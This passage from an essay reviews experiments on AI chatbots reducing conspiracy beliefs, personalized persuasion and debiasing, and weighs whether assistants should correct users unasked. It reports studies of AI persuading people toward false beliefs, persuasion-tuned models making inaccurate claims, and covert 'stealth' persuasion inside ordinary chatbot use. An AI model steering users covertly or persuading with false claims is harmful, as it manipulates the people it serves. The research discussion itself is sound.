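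Sixty percent of participants, chosen at random, then discussed their theory with the model, which had their reasons and rating and was instructed to "very effectively persuade" them to give the theory up. The other 40 percent talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the same sentence again. The study needed the unrelated chats for comparison because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time, regardless of what happens in between. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

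Belief fell by 21 percent among people who had discussed their theory and by 1 percent among the others, a difference of 16.8 points. The second experiment left out the opening list of 15 theories, which might have suggested ideas to people, and the difference was 12.3 points. It was 11 points in another sample, from a survey company whose participants tend to be less attentive.

The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Average belief had barely moved since the end of the conversation. About 14 percent of participants did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had gone back to their original ratings, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

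The conversations reduced belief in many kinds of conspiracy theory, including some that people hold for political reasons. Belief fell by about 11 points for claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election and about 12 points for claims of plots behind the COVID-19 pandemic. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world.

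A persuasive AI could achieve these results with false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories in such conversations. For the 2024 study, a professional fact-checker examined 128 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims, taken from sample conversations about 11 kinds of theory, and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. That is a good record, though the claims are a small sample from thousands of conversations.

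About 1 percent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and the change in their belief differed significantly from that of people who named false theories. This is encouraging, but the estimate is very imprecise because so few people named a true conspiracy.

### The correction

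In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about a 2024 article by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Such a notice alerts readers to possible problems with an article while the journal examines them. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the article and the published analysis code applied the rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that an error in merging code added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported both faults to the journal themselves after learning that some of their published figures were hard to reproduce.

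Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on September 29, 2026. According to *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190, and the average fall in belief is still about 20 percent. The more detailed figures above come from the original article, so some may have changed slightly.

Neither fault concerns the conversations themselves, and other experiments have since found similar effects. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. These experiments are valuable because the original team, with various colleagues, ran many of the other trials. Nyhan also argued that journals should rerun authors'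 analyses before publication, which might have caught both faults two years earlier.

### Why the conversations work

GPT-4 Turbo's replies contained facts, but they were also long and polite, and participants may have considered the machine neutral. Any of these might have changed people's minds. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) varied them one at a time. In the first of its two experiments, 1,290 believers each had one of eight versions of the original conversation with GPT-4.

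| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Open aim | They told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Informing | They told the AI to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Short | They told the AI to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
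| General statement | They left the participant's own evidence out of the sentence she rated | 13.3 |
| Early rating | They asked for the first rating before the participant set out her evidence | 10.3 |
| No evidence | They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence clearly differed from the original. In that version the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91 percent of its opening messages, it asked them to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. Belief fell by 3.8 points, about a third as much as in the original. Some of that fall may not be due to persuasion, since people in the second experiment who chatted about something unrelated also lowered their ratings, by 1.4 points.

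The other seven results are less precise than they look in the table. No comparison could reliably detect a difference smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the original effect. Telling people the AI's aim might therefore reduce the effect by a few points. But for each version with evidence, Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97 percent that it kept at least half of the effect.

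Participants who knew the AI's aim still changed their minds almost as much as those who didn't. This weakens one possible argument for steering Tom silently, that he would stop listening once he knew what the assistant was trying to do.

The informing version acted much like a model following OpenAI's rule, which is to give a believer in a flat Earth the facts without trying to persuade him. On this evidence, an AI that follows the rule would change people's minds about as much as one that tries to. However, the AI in the experiment knew what each person believed and why, and it responded to those reasons. Tom's question about Mars contains no claim about Apollo, so these results don't show that an accurate reply about the length of the flight would affect his other beliefs.

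The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and 903 believers. Belief fell by 14.6 points among participants who had a full conversation and by 11.8 points among those who instead received a single AI message answering the reasons they had given. After adjusting for changes in belief after unrelated chats, Costello and colleagues estimated that one message had 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 percent.

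This is probably the paper's most useful result for an assistant, because most of the benefit seems to come from the first reply, while the autonomy objection grows stronger as the argument gets longer. If Tom's assistant knows his reasons for the belief, it can give him one good counterargument and then stop. Continuing might reduce his belief by a few more points, but it would take up much more of his evening.

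### What the AI told people

The AI often used very specific evidence in these conversations. For example, it claimed that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge, which explains how it could stand out from its pole without wind. It also claimed that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for over fifty years. In the first experiment, conversations contained about 13 specific factual claims on average when the AI could use evidence, and fewer than one when it couldn't.

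Language models also rated how much the AI's opening messages used different methods of persuasion. Belief fell further when those messages contained more evidence or cited more sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy were not linked to larger falls. The researchers did not randomly vary how much a message used each method, so this evidence is weaker than the comparisons between the eight versions, but it is consistent with what participants wrote afterwards. Those who had lowered their ratings mostly mentioned facts and logic, and few mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Some of those whose ratings had not changed complained that the AI was biased or that its evidence was weak.

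People who trusted AI more changed their minds more. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that even people with fairly low trust lowered their belief ratings about 11 points more than similar people who had talked about something else. Deference to a machine may therefore contribute to the effect, but it doesn't explain most of it.

They also asked participants whether their friends and relatives shared the belief, which bears on Marshall's worry about beliefs tied to friendships. A conversation still lowered belief by about 7 points among the quarter of participants whose friends and relatives agreed with them most. So evidence may still influence Tom even if his oldest friends also doubt the moon landing. But the result doesn't answer Marshall's moral objection, and no one measured whether the participants' friendships suffered.

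People who had already heard many counterarguments changed their beliefs about as much as those who hadn't. The effect was smaller among those who thought the earlier counterarguments had been weak. Tom might belong to this group if he has spent years arguing about Apollo online.

### When people follow advice without reasons

Reasons seem to matter less when people ask an AI for moral advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave people a moral dilemma and advice, with or without an argument for it. People followed the advice as readily without the argument as with it, even when the researchers attributed it to a human moral advisor. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma.

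This result need not contradict *Just the Facts*. Someone facing a dilemma wants a decision and may not have a settled view, so any recommendation can sway them. The conspiracy believers initially rated their belief at about 80 out of 100 on average and had reasons that needed an answer. But the result does mean that the findings about conspiracy theories don't justify the general claim that AI persuades people only by giving them evidence.

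Maya could be in either position. If she has thought hard about her six-week estimate, she will probably want to see her twelve past projects before she changes it. If six weeks was a guess, she might accept "nine weeks" from her assistant without looking at the record, and would accept "five weeks" just as easily. If the assistant is right, her schedule might improve in both cases, but she would learn something about her estimates only in the first.

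### Other speakers and other subjects

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 955 people, Boissin and colleagues found that belief fell by similar amounts whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the results held even when the researchers assumed that everyone who left early had not changed their mind. Being seen as an AI may even make chatbots less persuasive about health-related theories. According to the full title of another paper, *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, chatbots succeed "despite" people seeing them as AI.

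If the speaker matters so little, a well-informed person should be able to do what the AI does, but few people know enough. An expert on Apollo may know nothing about the collapse of the World Trade Center, and almost no one is prepared for every theory a stranger might bring up.

Researchers have also tried the method on prejudice. In an experiment with 1,224 American adults, some of them in comparison groups, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued with people who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The conversations substantially reduced belief in the theories, and participants who had begun with an unfavorable view of Jews came to see them more favorably. This matters because many people think facts can't change such beliefs, which they regard as part of the believer's identity.

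In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues found that tailored conversations reduced false beliefs about stolen elections. This is in line with the original study, in which false beliefs about the 2020 election fell by about 11 points. Vote counts, court records and audits can provide evidence for or against claims of fraud, but no set of facts can make a preference for a candidate false.

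AI can change such preferences too, but the changes seem to fade faster. PsyPost reports on experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots tried to influence voters. About a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, whereas the conspiracy believers in the 2024 study had kept nearly all of theirs after two months. In experiments during election seasons in Canada and Poland, chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when they could not use facts and evidence, a loss similar to the one in *Just the Facts*.

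A plausible explanation for the difference in durability is that a person who learns that the Apollo flag had a rod in it won't easily return to thinking that the wind held it up, while a voter who warms to a candidate after a conversation will soon hear the case against that candidate again from friends and advertising. However, the experiments differed in many other ways, and none tested this explanation directly.

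### Theories about events that have just happened

An AI has much less published evidence to draw on after a sudden event than it has about Apollo, which has been documented for decades. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments in the days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024 and after another killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Their analysis included 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 with such views about the second. Some argued about their theory with one of Google's Gemini models, while others debated cats and dogs with it. A third group read 15 checked facts about the event, with references to news organizations.

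The debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the debate about pets after the Trump shooting, and by 7.5 points more after Kirk's death. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts, so the list alone must have lowered it by only a point or so. After the Trump shooting, the list did better on the more general question of whether there had been a cover-up or conspiracy, where it was about half as effective as the conversation.

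The AI adjusted its arguments to the information available. Almost nothing was public about the motives of the man who shot Trump, so in those conversations the model presented fewer facts than usual and put more emphasis on how little anyone knew, on open-ended questions and on the need for credible sources. A large amount of counterevidence therefore can't fully explain the effect in this case. Costello and colleagues suggest that the beliefs may not have been firmly held yet, since believers had as little evidence as everyone else.

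The conversation about the Trump shooting made people less sure of a conspiracy but didn't make them trust the official explanation more, which may have been reasonable because there was hardly an official explanation. There was one after Kirk's death, and trust in it rose by about 5 points compared with the debate about pets.

In 34 conversations, the AI wrongly told people that no one had murdered Kirk, presumably because its training data came from before his death. Excluding these conversations did not change the immediate results, but they show a risk of having an assistant correct users unasked. Anyone who knows that Kirk is dead will notice this mistake at once, but someone with a false theory about a less famous event might not notice a similar one.

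### Whether the effect spreads to other beliefs

A bias is a tendency, so an assistant meant to debias Tom would have to change more than his view of one event. The 2024 study provides some evidence on whether a conversation can do this. In its first experiment, participants rated the 15 well-known theories again after the conversation, and their average rating fell by 3 points. Two months later it was still 2.5 points lower than at the start. The comparison group, who had talked about something else, raised their ratings slightly. For theories that a participant had believed at the outset, the fall was larger, about 9 points, though the comparison group also lowered their ratings of such theories by about 3 points.

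The experiments on new events included follow-ups about later events. Two months after the Trump shooting, the authorities charged a second gunman, who had been hiding on Trump's property, with attempted assassination. Of the people with conspiratorial views in the first experiment, 270 answered questions about this new event. Those who had argued with the AI had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth.

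In a larger follow-up to the Kirk experiment, with an analysis registered in advance, researchers asked 872 people about an attack on a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. Those who had argued with the AI about Kirk were as likely as the others to suspect a conspiracy behind the attack. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up.

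A debunking dialogue therefore mostly changes the belief it is about, and its effect on other beliefs is small and uncertain. If Tom's general tendency to see secret plots led him to believe the moon landing was staged, an argument about Apollo could correct that belief but leave most of the tendency in place. The method is better at correcting errors than at removing biases, though an assistant might use it for both.

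None of these trials tested the planning fallacy or overconfidence. They suggest only that specific evidence, such as the dates of her own projects, may help Maya more than an appeal to be realistic. Even if that evidence improved one estimate, it would not show that her later estimates would improve.

### What a 20 percent fall leaves

In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the average rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9. If Tom began at 80 and moved by the average amount, he would still think NASA probably staged the moon landing. Of the participants who began above the midpoint of 50, 23 percent ended below it. The figure was 16.5 percent in the paper's first experiment and 27 percent in the first experiment of the 2024 study, as originally reported. So most of these participants still believed their theory to some degree or were undecided.

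Individual results also varied widely around the average. Costello and colleagues analyzed written explanations from 1,058 participants who had received evidence in the first experiment. Of these, 474 (45 percent) had not lowered their rating at all, while some of the others had lowered theirs by more than 20 points. Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof condition requires that everyone is highly likely to benefit. A conversation that leaves nearly half of participants as sure as before, or surer, doesn't meet that condition, though it may still be well worth having.

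Even someone whose belief in a false theory only drops from 95 to 70 has become more accurate and may listen more carefully to the next piece of evidence. Costello and colleagues also found in 2024 that people who had discussed their theory said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promote it and to ignore or argue with people who believe it, but no one checked whether they followed through.

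Researchers often report the size of such effects in standard deviations (SDs) so they can compare studies that used different scales. One SD is the typical spread of people's answers on a measure. The table compares the debunking conversations, or the single message, with conversations about something else. The first three rows use the figures in the original 2024 article.

| Experiment | Fall in belief (points) | Fall in belief (SDs) |
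| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 study, first experiment | 16.8 | 1.15 |
| 2024 study, second experiment | 12.3 | 0.79 |
| 2024 study, less attentive sample | 11.0 | 0.53 |
| *Just the Facts*, full conversation | 13.1 | 0.88 |
| *Just the Facts*, single message | 10.3 | 0.69 |
| Trump shooting | 7.0 | 0.38 |
| Kirk assassination | 7.5 | 0.37 |

Changes in points give a better idea than changes in SDs of how far people moved. Most of these experiments admitted only people who had rated their theory at 50 or higher, so the starting ratings were close together and the SD was small, which makes an effect measured in SDs look large. In the Kirk experiment, belief in people's own theories and belief in a cover-up both fell by 7.5 points, but the first fall was 0.37 SD and the second 0.29 SD, because answers about a cover-up varied more to begin with.

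Earlier methods of countering conspiracy theories had an average effect of about 0.16 SD, according to a meta-analysis that Costello and colleagues cite. The effect measured for AI is several times as large, but the comparison isn't fair because much of the earlier work tried to make people resistant to conspiracy theories in general, or argued against a particular theory to people who didn't necessarily believe it.

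Fact-checks written by people can also work well. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested them in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom and reported in 2021 that the fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. That is about 15 percent of the scale's range, and the AI conversations reduced beliefs by a similar share of the scale used to measure them. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. But these fact-checks mostly dealt with particular claims in the news, which people may believe less firmly than a theory they have chosen to describe and defend.

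The closest comparison comes from the experiments on new events, in which people with the same kinds of belief read either a list of facts or the AI's replies. The AI did clearly better than the list on people's own theories. But in 2022, Sacha Altay and colleagues found that a chatbot with arguments for the safety of genetically modified food persuaded people no better than a list of the same arguments. That chatbot gave prewritten answers, so it could not respond to each person's particular reasons. Newer AI may do better mainly because it can find the right fact for each person.

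All this evidence comes from trials in which people who had agreed to take part answered questions on a scale. Wardle (2026) objects that research in the field has mostly treated persuasion as a short-term change in attitude. The two-month follow-up in the 2024 study partly addresses this objection, but no one knows whether participants went on to read different sources or talk differently with their friends.

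Participants in the trials also had more reason to stay in the conversation than an assistant's users do. Those in the 2024 study were there to earn money, and the researchers doubted that many committed believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. Tom, who only wanted to know how long it takes to get to Mars, could close the window after the first paragraph. Some people left even the trials. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit after being assigned to argue with the AI about their theory. Only three quit the debate about cats and dogs, which had about half as many people, and no one quit the list of facts. The researchers still found an effect when they counted everyone who quit as unmoved.

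## Does knowing the user's tendencies make correction better?

The debunking trials used argument tailoring, in which the AI answered the reasons each person had just typed in. It had almost no other information about that person. An assistant with a user model could also use person tailoring, fitting its reply to the user's age, politics, friends or the biases it has detected over the years.

An assistant can tailor an argument to what a user says without knowing anything else about them, so the success of argument tailoring is not in itself evidence that an assistant should know its users well. Suppose Tom says that the Apollo flag waved although there is no wind on the moon. The assistant needs only that sentence to tell him about the rod along the flag's top edge. If it knows that he is a keen photographer who distrusts the government, it could instead talk about exposure times and avoid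 quoting officials. That requires a record of him and raises worries about privacy and manipulation that a direct answer to his remark does not.

Maya's case is less clear-cut because her record is about her projects as well as her. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an older scheme that divides tailoring into signals that a message is meant for a particular person, feedback that tells them about themselves, and content matched to whatever drives their behavior. Telling Maya about her overruns is feedback. Trials of AI persuasion have mostly tested matched content, so showing Maya her own dates might work even if matching does not.

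### Tests of person tailoring

In the largest test, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. The models tried to persuade each participant of one of 707 political positions, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

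The researchers tried three ways of using information about the participant. First, they gave the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. Second, they trained models on conversations that came with this information plus nine personal and political details, such as age and party. Third, they trained a second model on all of this data to pick, from several possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that person. Without personalization, a conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

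All three methods tailored the argument to the participant's own reasons as well as her traits, so the effect due to her traits alone may be even smaller. The comparison also measures only the benefit of having this information in advance. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, so a model without a profile could still respond to any reasons the participant raised.

Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked much better, adding 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, so knowing the person helped about as much as one or two more claims. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. A company that tuned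 a debiasing assistant to change as many minds as possible could spread new errors.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no benefit from tailoring messages to the person. They had GPT-4 argue against Americans' views on immigration (1,862 people) and on politics in school classrooms (1,819 people). Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that drew on personal and political details they had given at the start of the survey. Two more groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4. It argued directly with one group. With the other, it conducted a "motivational interview", in which it offered no new arguments and encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their minds.

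Attitudes mostly moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points, so they would have missed a gain as small as 0.43. The direct conversation also did no better than a single message, whereas Hackenburg's team found GPT-4o 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. It is therefore unclear how much even argument tailoring helps with political opinions. The motivational interview was often the weakest method and had no clear effect on immigration attitudes. This is a mild warning for Socratic assistants, although they are not meant to persuade people of a chosen position.

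*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show a large gain from giving an AI personal details about the person it was debating. In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after the debate. GPT-4 with these details raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent's side by 81 percent, compared with a human opponent who had no details. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 percent, which could easily be chance. Human opponents did not benefit from having the details.

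Testing whether personalization helps requires comparing GPT-4 with and without a personal profile. The article reported a statistically significant advantage for GPT-4 with the profile, but this came from a calculation error. The team's *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, gives 49 percent higher odds with the profile, with a confidence interval from 3 percent lower to 128 percent higher (P = 0.07). So GPT-4 with a profile beat people at short debates, but the experiment doesn't establish that the profile was the reason.

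### Why the results may differ

The interval is so wide that the three studies may not disagree. If they do, the design of the debates could explain it. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for facts, so choosing the right sentence may have mattered more. They also assigned participants a side at random. Someone told to defend school uniforms may not care about them, and may change her rating more easily than Tom would change his mind about Apollo. Even with a profile, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over human opponents on the topics people felt most strongly about.

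Tailoring an argument to a person can help only if different people respond differently to the same argument. If the rod in the flag convinces photographers and plumbers equally well, it doesn't help to know that Tom is a photographer. The small gain in the largest study suggests that such differences are usually modest, at least for the details researchers have tried. Argyle and colleagues point out that background information that is harder to obtain might help more, as might repeated contact. An assistant that Tom has used for years would have both, but none of these three studies tested one.

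*Personalized to Persuade* also attributes the conflicting findings to differences in how researchers use personalization. It mentions three experiments on political persuasion in which the chatbot's answers took account of participants' stated political preferences. A post hoc analysis of these experiments ranked personalization as the most effective strategy, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

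A company could also mislead itself by asking users which replies they found convincing, because users are poor judges of whether tailoring works and whether it has worked on them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which people rated AI models that shared their opinions as the most persuasive, although those models changed opinions the least. In the paper's own experiment, people noticed when the AI was using information about them, but their rankings still moved toward the AI's.

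### Personalized advice over five days

People would use a debiasing assistant for months, but most of the persuasion experiments lasted minutes. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's AI had a summary of a long survey about the person's life and personality, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's had no personal information.

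Most of the expected effects of personalization did not appear. As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the AI and found it more competent and useful, by similar amounts. Personalization didn't make people accept more of the impossible suggestions in a test at the end. In an exploratory analysis, people whose AI had remembered them accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions.

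After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing to take the AI's advice, by 0.35 SD with memory and 0.41 SD with the survey, by the researchers' calculation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent an AI that seems to know them before they have built rapport with it. But on the first day the AI with memory had nothing to remember, only instructions on how to personalize its answers, and those instructions may have put people off. The gap narrowed during the week, particularly in the survey group.

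The experiment tested advice rather than correction, and nobody checked whether the advice was good. Still, it gives an assistant a reason not to begin by diagnosing the user's biases. If Maya links her calendar on Monday and hears about her twelve late projects on Tuesday, she may listen less than she would a month later. The experiment also suggests how a user model grows. The number of personal details people shared rose in every group, but faster among those whose AI remembered earlier sessions.

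### Training a habit of judgment

Changing someone's opinion about immigration is different from changing how she weighs evidence, and some of the best research on the latter predates chatbots like ChatGPT. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a 30-minute training video with a computer game that took about an hour. Both explained three biases and ways to counter them. In the first game, the player looks for a missing neighbor and makes judgments in situations designed to bring out the biases. After each level she learns how biased her judgments were, then practices on new problems and gets immediate feedback.

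The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining people's behavior by their character when their situation would explain it. The second covered judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, assuming that other people think as we do, and anchoring. The researchers measured bias on a scale from 0 to 100 before the training, immediately after it, and two or three months later.

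| Experiment | Training | Immediate fall in bias | Fall at follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (243 people) | Game | 46% | 35% after two months |
| First | Video | 19% | 20% after two months |
| Second (238 people) | Game | 32% | 24% after three months |
| Second | Video | 26% | 19% after three months |

The participant counts include everyone who completed the laboratory session, about a fifth of whom did not complete the follow-up. In the first experiment, participants also improved on types of confirmation bias that the game had not taught, and this improvement lasted. Debunking dialogues had only a small and uncertain effect on beliefs they did not discuss. The game results are therefore better evidence than the dialogue results that training can weaken a tendency as well as correct an error.

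The individual feedback may explain why the game worked better than the video, but the game also took twice as long, gave people practice and taught them some logic and statistics. Morewedge and colleagues say more research is needed to find the reason. On anchoring, the game worked no better than the video. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement could come from taking similar tests again. The feedback relied only on the player's answers during the game, so it didn't require a long record of her. An assistant could copy this by asking Maya to estimate ten small tasks this week and showing her on Friday how she did.

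*Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field* reports an experiment on whether the benefits of these games carry over to decisions outside the laboratory. Trained participants were more likely to choose the best solution to a case, according to PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*. This is encouraging, but it is a single result. Other attempts have achieved less. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, by researchers who reviewed efforts to teach young people to think more clearly, describes the effects as modest even where the teaching worked.

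Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a much simpler method in *Considering the opposite*. They led people to consider possibilities that conflicted with their beliefs, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made those possibilities more obvious. One experiment examined how people interpret new evidence on social issues, and the other examined how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

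This is probably because the instruction gives people something to do. Most people think they are already being fair, so telling them to "be fair" changes little. To consider the opposite, Tom might ask what he would expect to find on the moon if the landings had happened, and Maya might imagine that the project finished three weeks late and list what went wrong. An assistant can suggest either exercise without knowing anything about the user's past errors.

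### How often the assistant would be right

The assistant also has to notice a bias before correcting it. A brief literature search in December 2026 found no trial that measured whether a user's judgment improved after an AI detected and corrected a bias in it, though the search may have missed trials described in other terms. Two recent studies address parts of the problem.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tested 1,648 people on choice problems that reveal the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. Language models then predicted individual choices from earlier dialogue and demographic information. According to the study, a model can look accurate by always predicting the biased choice. Similarly,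 an assistant that called all of Maya's estimates optimistic would look accurate if most of them were.

Human researchers identified the biases in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026). They watched 14 developers work with AI tools while thinking aloud, recorded 2,013 actions and classified 48.8 percent as biased. But their 15 categories are broad and include "instant gratification". When they had tried an older set of categories, the labels correlated only weakly with whether developers later had to undo those actions. An AI that reads only a chat would have less evidence than researchers with screen recordings, and it would also have to decide what counts as bias.

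How far a user can trust the assistant's flags depends on how often the user's judgments are biased. Suppose that 30 of Maya's next 100 judgments are biased, and that her assistant flags 80 percent of the biased ones and 20 percent of the unbiased ones. It then makes 24 correct flags and 14 false ones, so 63 percent of its flags are correct. If only 10 of the 100 judgments are biased, the same assistant makes 8 correct flags and 18 false ones, so only 31 percent are correct. In general, the share of flags that are correct is bh / (bh + (1 − b)f), where b is the share of judgments that are biased, h is the share of biased judgments that the assistant flags, and f is the share of unbiased judgments that it flags.

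| Distorted judgments per 100 | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 31% |
| 30 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 63% |
| 49 (close to the developers' rate) | 39 | 10 | 10 | 79% |
| 80 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 94% |

The 80 percent catch rate and 20 percent false-flag rate are assumptions, since nobody has measured either for a real assistant. If 10 in 100 judgments are distorted, 31 percent of the assistant's flags would be correct at those rates. Cutting false flags from 20 to 5 percent of sound judgments would raise that share to 64 percent, while catching every distorted judgment would raise it only to 36 percent. Developers should therefore work on reducing false flags first.

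Knowing the user could help most in choosing which judgments to flag. Maya may be biased in a tenth of her judgments overall but in most of her deadlines. An assistant that has her dates can concentrate on deadlines, where its flags would usually be right. Those dates give it little reason to doubt her other judgments, such as her budgets or her opinion of a job applicant, so it can leave them alone. For Tom, the assistant has one example of a false belief and no comparable record, so it can't tell whether he belongs in the top or bottom row of the table.

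### Correcting too much

An assistant can be right about a user's bias and still give bad advice if the user has already corrected for it. Suppose Maya's first guess for a new project is 7 weeks, but she knows she tends to underestimate, so she tells the assistant 10. The assistant multiplies that by 1.5, the ratio of actual to estimated time in her record, and recommends 15. But that ratio is based on her old, uncorrected estimates, so it should be applied to her first guess, which gives 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 weeks. Her own correction was almost exactly right, and the assistant's estimate is four and a half weeks too long, which might lose her the client.

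The assistant could avoid this by asking whether 10 weeks already includes an allowance. It could also ignore her estimate and look at how long similar projects took, which is close to what Trout recommended. But she may not know how much she adjusted, and she may have done few similar projects.

The same problem arises if the assistant's reminders work. Suppose Maya's next four estimates are exactly right. The average ratio over all sixteen projects is then (12 × 1.5 + 4 × 1) / 16 = 1.375, and an assistant that used this average would turn an accurate estimate of 10 weeks into almost 14. The assistant has to give recent projects more weight, but four projects are too few to show that she has changed for good. If she made those estimates with the assistant's help, they also don't show how well she would estimate alone.

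A mistaken belief can sometimes help the person who holds it. Morewedge and colleagues mention some evidence that smokers overestimate the health risks of smoking, so correcting them might make them smoke more. Maya's optimism could also help her if it gets her to accept projects that turn out well. An assistant that tracks only her deadlines would never learn this. Debiasing does not always make people overcorrect, however. PsyPost notes that in the field experiment with the training game, the trained participants made better choices than the others.

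### Consequences for the four views

The case for correcting users unasked depends on the assistant being right about them. If only a tenth of judgments are biased, more than two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms, and it would be hard to argue that everyone is likely to benefit. The case is much stronger for judgments like Maya's deadlines, which have a record of outcomes. Making the assistant's arguments more effective doesn't justify collecting data on Tom's politics and personality, because the measured gain is so small.

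This small gain helps the case of critics who object on grounds of autonomy. In the largest study, leaving out the personal information would have reduced a nine-point effect by only about half a point. False flags also strengthen the critics' complaint about insult, because the judgments of an assistant that is wrong more often than right aren't well founded. But critics shouldn't assume that tailoring is harmless because its effect is small, since half a point could matter in an election if an AI tailored its arguments to millions of people.

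Getting the user's consent first can make corrections more accurate as well as more respectful. People are likely to ask for help with errors they have already noticed, which are probably frequent ones. Maya can restrict the assistant to deadlines and agree to always give it her first guess, which removes the double correction. Training like the game's also needs a willing user, since it takes an hour of effort. Before she agrees, Maya should know how often the assistant's flags are wrong, which a company can't tell her until it has measured it.

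The persuasion experiments give the most support to the view that assistants should target no one, because an assistant that answers people's stated reasons loses little by ignoring their traits. It could also prompt everyone who asks for a schedule to consider the opposite, for example by asking what might delay the project. That would help Maya. But suppose her colleague Ravi habitually overestimates and finishes in half the time he predicts. The same question might lead him to add two more weeks. He needs to consider what could make the project go faster, and the assistant can know this only from his record. Under the strict version of this view, it may not use that record when he asks only for a schedule.

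## What happens when correction is unrequested or hidden

If an assistant used Ravi's record when he had asked only for a schedule, he would get a correction he never requested. The debunking trials can't show how he would react, because their participants had agreed to discuss a belief with an AI for pay. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) points out that nearly all research on AI persuasion likewise measures what happens once a persuasive conversation has begun. Its experiment instead inserted the arguments into people's everyday use of a chatbot and concealed the purpose.

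### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

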